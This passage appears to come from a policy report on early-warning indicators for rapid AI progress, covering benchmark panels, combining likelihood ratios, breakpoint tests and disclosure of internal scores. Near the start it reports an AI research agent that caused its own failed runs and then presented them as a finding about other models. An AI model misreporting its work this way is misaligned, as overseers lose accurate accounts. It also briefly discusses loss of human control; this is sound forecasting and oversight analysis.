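The missing 35% was probably the harder part. The models did well at coding and data analysis and could suggest promising research directions, but they struggled to design usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

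In November, Hong reported a second round with newer models. Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly tied on the ECI. Again, no model met the standard on any task. The 17-point gap equals about two of the 11 tasks, so its size is uncertain, but a forecaster who relied on the ECI alone would have had no reason to expect a gap.

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published a broader test in the same month. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and that almost every model scored zero in finance and law. Less than four weeks later, Kan and colleagues reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2, the reverse of Epoch's order. If every task counts equally, the gap between the two models is about six of the 206 tasks, too few to settle which is better.

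SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the benchmark because it sells subscriptions to people who follow the AI industry. It built the tasks with 14 specialised data companies, which may hope to sell similar material to AI developers. It also chose fields where it expects AI to earn the most money. None of this makes the scores wrong, but GDPx covers much less of the economy than its name suggests. Some scores are also low because safety filters stopped a model from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity or alignment. A warning system has to measure what a model can do, so it needs scores from before the developer adds such filters.

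The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional.

| Test | What the score counts | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Criteria met | 65% (October) | 82% (November) |
| GDPx | Average task score | 12% (early November) | 19.3% (late November) |
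| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | 2.5% (at launch) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

All three scores rose quickly, so gains are reaching work that is hard to check. But some of the rise has other causes. The newer models in the Remote Labor Index also had better agent software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

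A much larger study suggests that such gains usually arrive gradually. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found mostly continuous, broad progress and little evidence of sudden jumps confined to a few tasks. If that holds for other work, forecasters should track the rate of improvement in late domains, because there may be no sudden jump to wait for.

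These tests do not include the slowest checks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked the model to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year with 20 minutes of human attention a month. The model screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a service for equipment sales representatives. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. But Mollick stopped the experiment before the model tried to run the business, so nobody knows whether it would have made money.

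### Four roles in a panel

A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), identifies the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap in current forecasting. No single domain can fill this gap, because indicators that move early tend to give more false alarms than those that move late. A small panel can combine early and late indicators if each domain has a definite role.

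| Role | Domain | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moves early | Mathematics | Success rate on open problems that outsiders chose |
| Helps cause faster AI progress | AI research, supported by coding | New methods found on unseen problems; share of code changes that maintainers accept |
| Moves late | Professional work, supported by experimental science | Tasks that meet an employer's full standard |
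| Measures speed directly | All domains together | Growth of a capability index; compute needed for a fixed score |

Mathematics works well as an early domain because answers are easy to check and thousands of problems remain unsolved. A jump in mathematical ability is weak evidence that AI will soon improve at office work too, but a long stall would be reassuring.

AI research has the closest causal link to faster progress, but many of its measures record only how much work AI does. InnovationEval comes closer to measuring discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how agents tried to match the gains from a recent training technique, which humans had developed and published in a paper the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human improvement. AI may therefore be speeding up research at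 Anthropic, as METR estimates, without being able to invent methods of that quality by itself.

A broader measure could show which parts of research AI is taking over. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch's own judgements, but having the same raters repeat them every few months could show whether automation was spreading from engineering to research strategy.

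Professional work is the late domain in the panel because it requires human judges and covers skills that developers find hard to train. Progress there would confirm that earlier gains have spread. Experimental science can also confirm this, but more slowly. Theoretical calculation is too similar to mathematics to include separately.

Time horizons don't get a separate role either, because METR's tasks overlap so much with coding. Time horizons are still useful for converting the gap between two domains into an estimated lag.

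The panel also needs a test of whether models learn from experience, because that affects how much new data each job will require. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July little evidence of improvement with practice. If models began to improve quickly, forecasters would have good reason to shorten their estimates of the lag between early and late domains.

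### Why signals cannot simply be added

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of being near, and three signals appear, each twice as likely if it is near as if it is not. If the signals are independent, the forecaster can multiply their likelihood ratios:

odds after the signals = odds before × 2 × 2 × 2

A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. If three independent signals each double the odds, the odds become 8 to 9, or a probability of about 47%. But if all three signals repeat the same information, the odds double only once and become 2 to 9, or about 18%.

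Most real cases fall in between. The general rule is to ask how much each signal adds once the earlier ones are known:

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B given A × ratio for C given A and B

If a rise in mathematics scores has a ratio of 2, and rises in coding and long tasks multiply it by 1.5 and 1.2, the combined ratio is 3.6 and the estimate rises to about 29%. These factors are invented, but the later signals have smaller ones because one better training run can raise all three scores.

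Signals add more to a warning system if they could fail for different reasons. A mathematics score from a proof-checker and a design score from a human judge share fewer errors than two scores from automatic tests. Two results from different developers are also better than two from the same developer, though competitors often adopt the same methods.

The rule for sounding an alarm also matters. The next table is based on three hypothetical independent signals, each of which appears 80% of the time if transformative AI is near and 40% of the time if it is not.

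| Sound the alarm if | Chance if near | Chance if not near | Estimate after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any signal appears | 99% | 78% | 12% |
| At least two appear | 90% | 35% | 22% |
| All three appear | 51% | 6% | 47% |

Waiting for all three signals makes the alarm more credible but misses almost half of the cases in which transformative AI is near. If the signals are copies of one another, all three rules raise an alarm equally often, 80% of the time if transformative AI is near and 40% of the time if it is not.

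Professional work is a late domain and may not change much until transformative AI is very close, so a lack of change there is little evidence about the next few years. A panel that required every domain to agree would give no warning until the last one changed, which would lose most of the notice provided by the others.

Recorded predictions are the best available source for the ratios. Mogensen and Stockton describe Ajeya Cotra's interest in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters predict specific developments six months, a year and five years ahead. If people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress each say beforehand how likely a score is, the ratio of their answers shows how much that score should change an observer's view. Recording the predictions also stops either group from reinterpreting the result afterwards.

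### Detecting a change in speed

The measure of speed is different from the other three because it concerns a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI and tested whether it could detect a sudden acceleration. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and some of its researchers took part. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate every model's capability from its benchmark scores.
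2. Keep mainly the models that set a record when they came out.
3. Fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and let the computer choose the date of the breakpoint that fits best.
4. Divide the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, such as 2, flag an acceleration.

Nobody knows the true capability of real models, so the researchers tested the method on simulated data where they had set the acceleration themselves. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

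The method also flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated pace never changed, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If it catches 90% of real accelerations, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, enough to raise the estimated probability that progress has doubled in speed from 10% to about 21%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide what to investigate, not as proof.

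A forecaster who reruns the test every month is also more likely to get a false alarm. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing from sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checks. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, while the simulations used a single sharp change.

On real data up to November 2025, the method detected a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and by 0.689 after it, about 1.95 times as fast and just below the threshold. The likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, although the estimated date is several months too early for that. A real change in speed is therefore not necessarily evidence that AI is automating AI research, and the panel needs a causal measure to explain the change.

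The history also shows why people should agree on a baseline in advance. For automated AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring progress, establishing a baseline trend, and deciding whether a new model breaks it. Doubling the pace from before April 2024 gives a threshold of 0.70 units a year, which AI had almost reached by 2025, while doubling the later pace gives 1.38. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace also depends on which baseline is used.

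Revisions to the index are another source of error. Lee's analysis gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but by late October Mantell and Stewart were reporting 169 and 166. At the recent pace of about 1.25 points a month, a three-point revision equals more than two months of progress. Whoever runs the monitor should keep the old estimates so that revisions aren't mistaken for changes in AI capabilities.

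### Replacing worn-out tests

Each test in the panel will eventually saturate. The coding benchmarks showed that evaluators should run the same models on both the old test and its replacement. Tests of professional work have an additional problem, because evaluators may remove tasks that AI has mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step itself.

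Removing solved tasks leaves more room to measure improvement, but it makes AI look less capable. For example, removing a task with a score of 100% from a set of 12 could lower the average from about 68% to 65%. Evaluators should therefore publish a separate count of retired tasks. That count may be more useful than the average, since an employer can hand over a task only when the whole result is good enough.

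New tests need checking before anyone relies on them. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October and approved one, called three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

Developers will also train for any test they can see, or for one that resembles it. Holding tasks back reduces this problem, and the simplest way to do that is to use material that didn't exist when the model was trained. For one cybersecurity test, OpenAI used software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, because models might have read about older ones. InnovationEval similarly depends on a new research paper, and the evaluators need another one once that paper enters the training data.

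A new version of a familiar task can show how much a model's performance depends on prior knowledge. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game nearly ten years old, and 35% at the hardest setting of this year's sequel, which is easier. Top human players win about 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. Astra did no worse relative to people on the sequel, despite having less prior knowledge of it, so memory can't account for all of its skill.

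Testing models on new material doesn't stop developers from training them on the same type of task. A developer can't train a model on next month's vulnerabilities, but it can train it on thousands of earlier ones. For the late domain, evaluators could choose an occupation at random each year and announce it only after the models are finished. This would cost more than reusing one benchmark, and scores from different occupations would be harder to compare, but developers could prepare only by making their models better at work in general.

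### Scores from models the public cannot see

Public tests can't give timely warning if companies keep their best models to themselves. Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores about every three months, covering important capabilities such as cybersecurity and software engineering. Mogensen and Stockton relate this to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the leading company releases products only slightly better than its competitors' while keeping its best models secret.

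If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and the breakpoint method needs another two to three months to detect an acceleration, outsiders learn of the acceleration five or six months after it starts. If the pace of progress had doubled, AI would by then have advanced as much as it used to in 10 to 12 months. Under Cotra's schedule, companies would publish each new internal score within three months, and after about six weeks on average.

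Benchmark scores would not be enough by themselves. Cotra would also like to know what fraction of a company's code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. Executives usually quote the share of code that AI writes, but a person may still check every line of it. When AI both writes and reviews the code, the company has handed over some of its decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that companies also track the number and length of experiments agents run, their error rates, and the kinds of problems researchers delegate.

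Companies may object that such figures help their competitors. Cotra considers two compromises. An outside body could combine the companies' figures and publish only an industry total, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's figures. Or a government agency could collect the figures in confidence, as central banks collect information from financial institutions. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret the evidence fast enough or persuade everyone else to act on it, and compares this arrangement to a pandemic in which only governments could see the infection data.

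The argument for publication is strongest for scores, which reveal little about how a company achieved them, and weaker for details of training methods. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed both the benefits and the drawbacks of confidential access. A sensible division would be for companies to publish a few scores and automation rates on a fixed date and let several outside evaluators inspect the rest. Companies would have to run the tests under agreed conditions, because otherwise they could lower a score by giving the model less time or computing power.

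### From signals to responses

A warning has little value unless somebody has decided how to respond to it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes tying responses to "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a more dangerous capability requires. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) uses the example of taking the contents of a vault, which requires several lesser skills. The paper arranges such skills along a causal gradient that ends in the dangerous capability, so developers can see how many steps remain.

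Precursory capabilities are necessary for a later outcome, whereas Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries only make later milestones more likely. If a skill is necessary, its absence rules the outcome out for now, but its presence may be only weak evidence that the outcome is near. It is hard to know whether a skill is necessary. Litt had expected high-quality mathematics to follow once AI could do six-month projects, but Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis before AI could do them. A missing precursor is therefore reassuring only if there is no other route to the outcome.

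Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) recommends that developers report these skills to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find them, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert one another and protect the information more strictly as a model got closer to the danger line. Companies could also write the skills into their safety policies as graded triggers. For automated AI research, an invented set of triggers might look like this:

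| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| AI achieves half of a human innovation's gain on a held-back problem | The company informs a safety institute and reports scores monthly |
| AI writes and reviews most changes to the company's code | Outside evaluators get continuing access to internal models |
| Evaluators find progress at twice the agreed baseline, probably because of AI | The company delays the next large training run until it passes a safety review |

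Responses should differ in strength because they differ in cost. If a response costs the same whether or not the danger is real, it is worth taking when:

probability of danger > cost of response ÷ (loss if the danger is real × share of the loss avoided)

Suppose the possible loss is 1,000 units. Monthly reporting costs 1 unit and would avoid 5% of the loss, so it is worthwhile above a probability of 2%. Delaying a training run costs 100 units and would avoid half the loss, so it is worthwhile only above 20%. The three signals in the earlier example put the probability at 47% if they are independent and 18% if they are copies. Both estimates justify monthly reporting, but only the first justifies the delay. Treating copies as independent could therefore delay a training run when the delay isn't worth its cost.

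Missed warnings could be much more harmful than false alarms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes risks that include the loss of human control over AI and the erosion of checks on power, and urges policymakers to urgently get more visibility into AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that faster research could also produce offensive capabilities before the defences against them. But false alarms delay AI's benefits and will be common. If a panel has a 10% chance of a false alarm each quarter, independently of other quarters, the chance of at least one within five years is about 88%. Responses to weak signals should therefore impose little burden, be easy to reverse, and end automatically if later evidence doesn't support them.

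Stronger responses often take longer to prepare, so they may need earlier triggers. If a government needs a year to set up emergency powers or train inspectors, and detection takes six months, the warning sign has to occur at least 18 months before the danger. A confirmed change in speed would probably come too late. The government would have to start preparing on evidence from mathematics or coding, with a high risk of a false alarm, and wait until the slower measures had changed before deciding whether to use the new powers.
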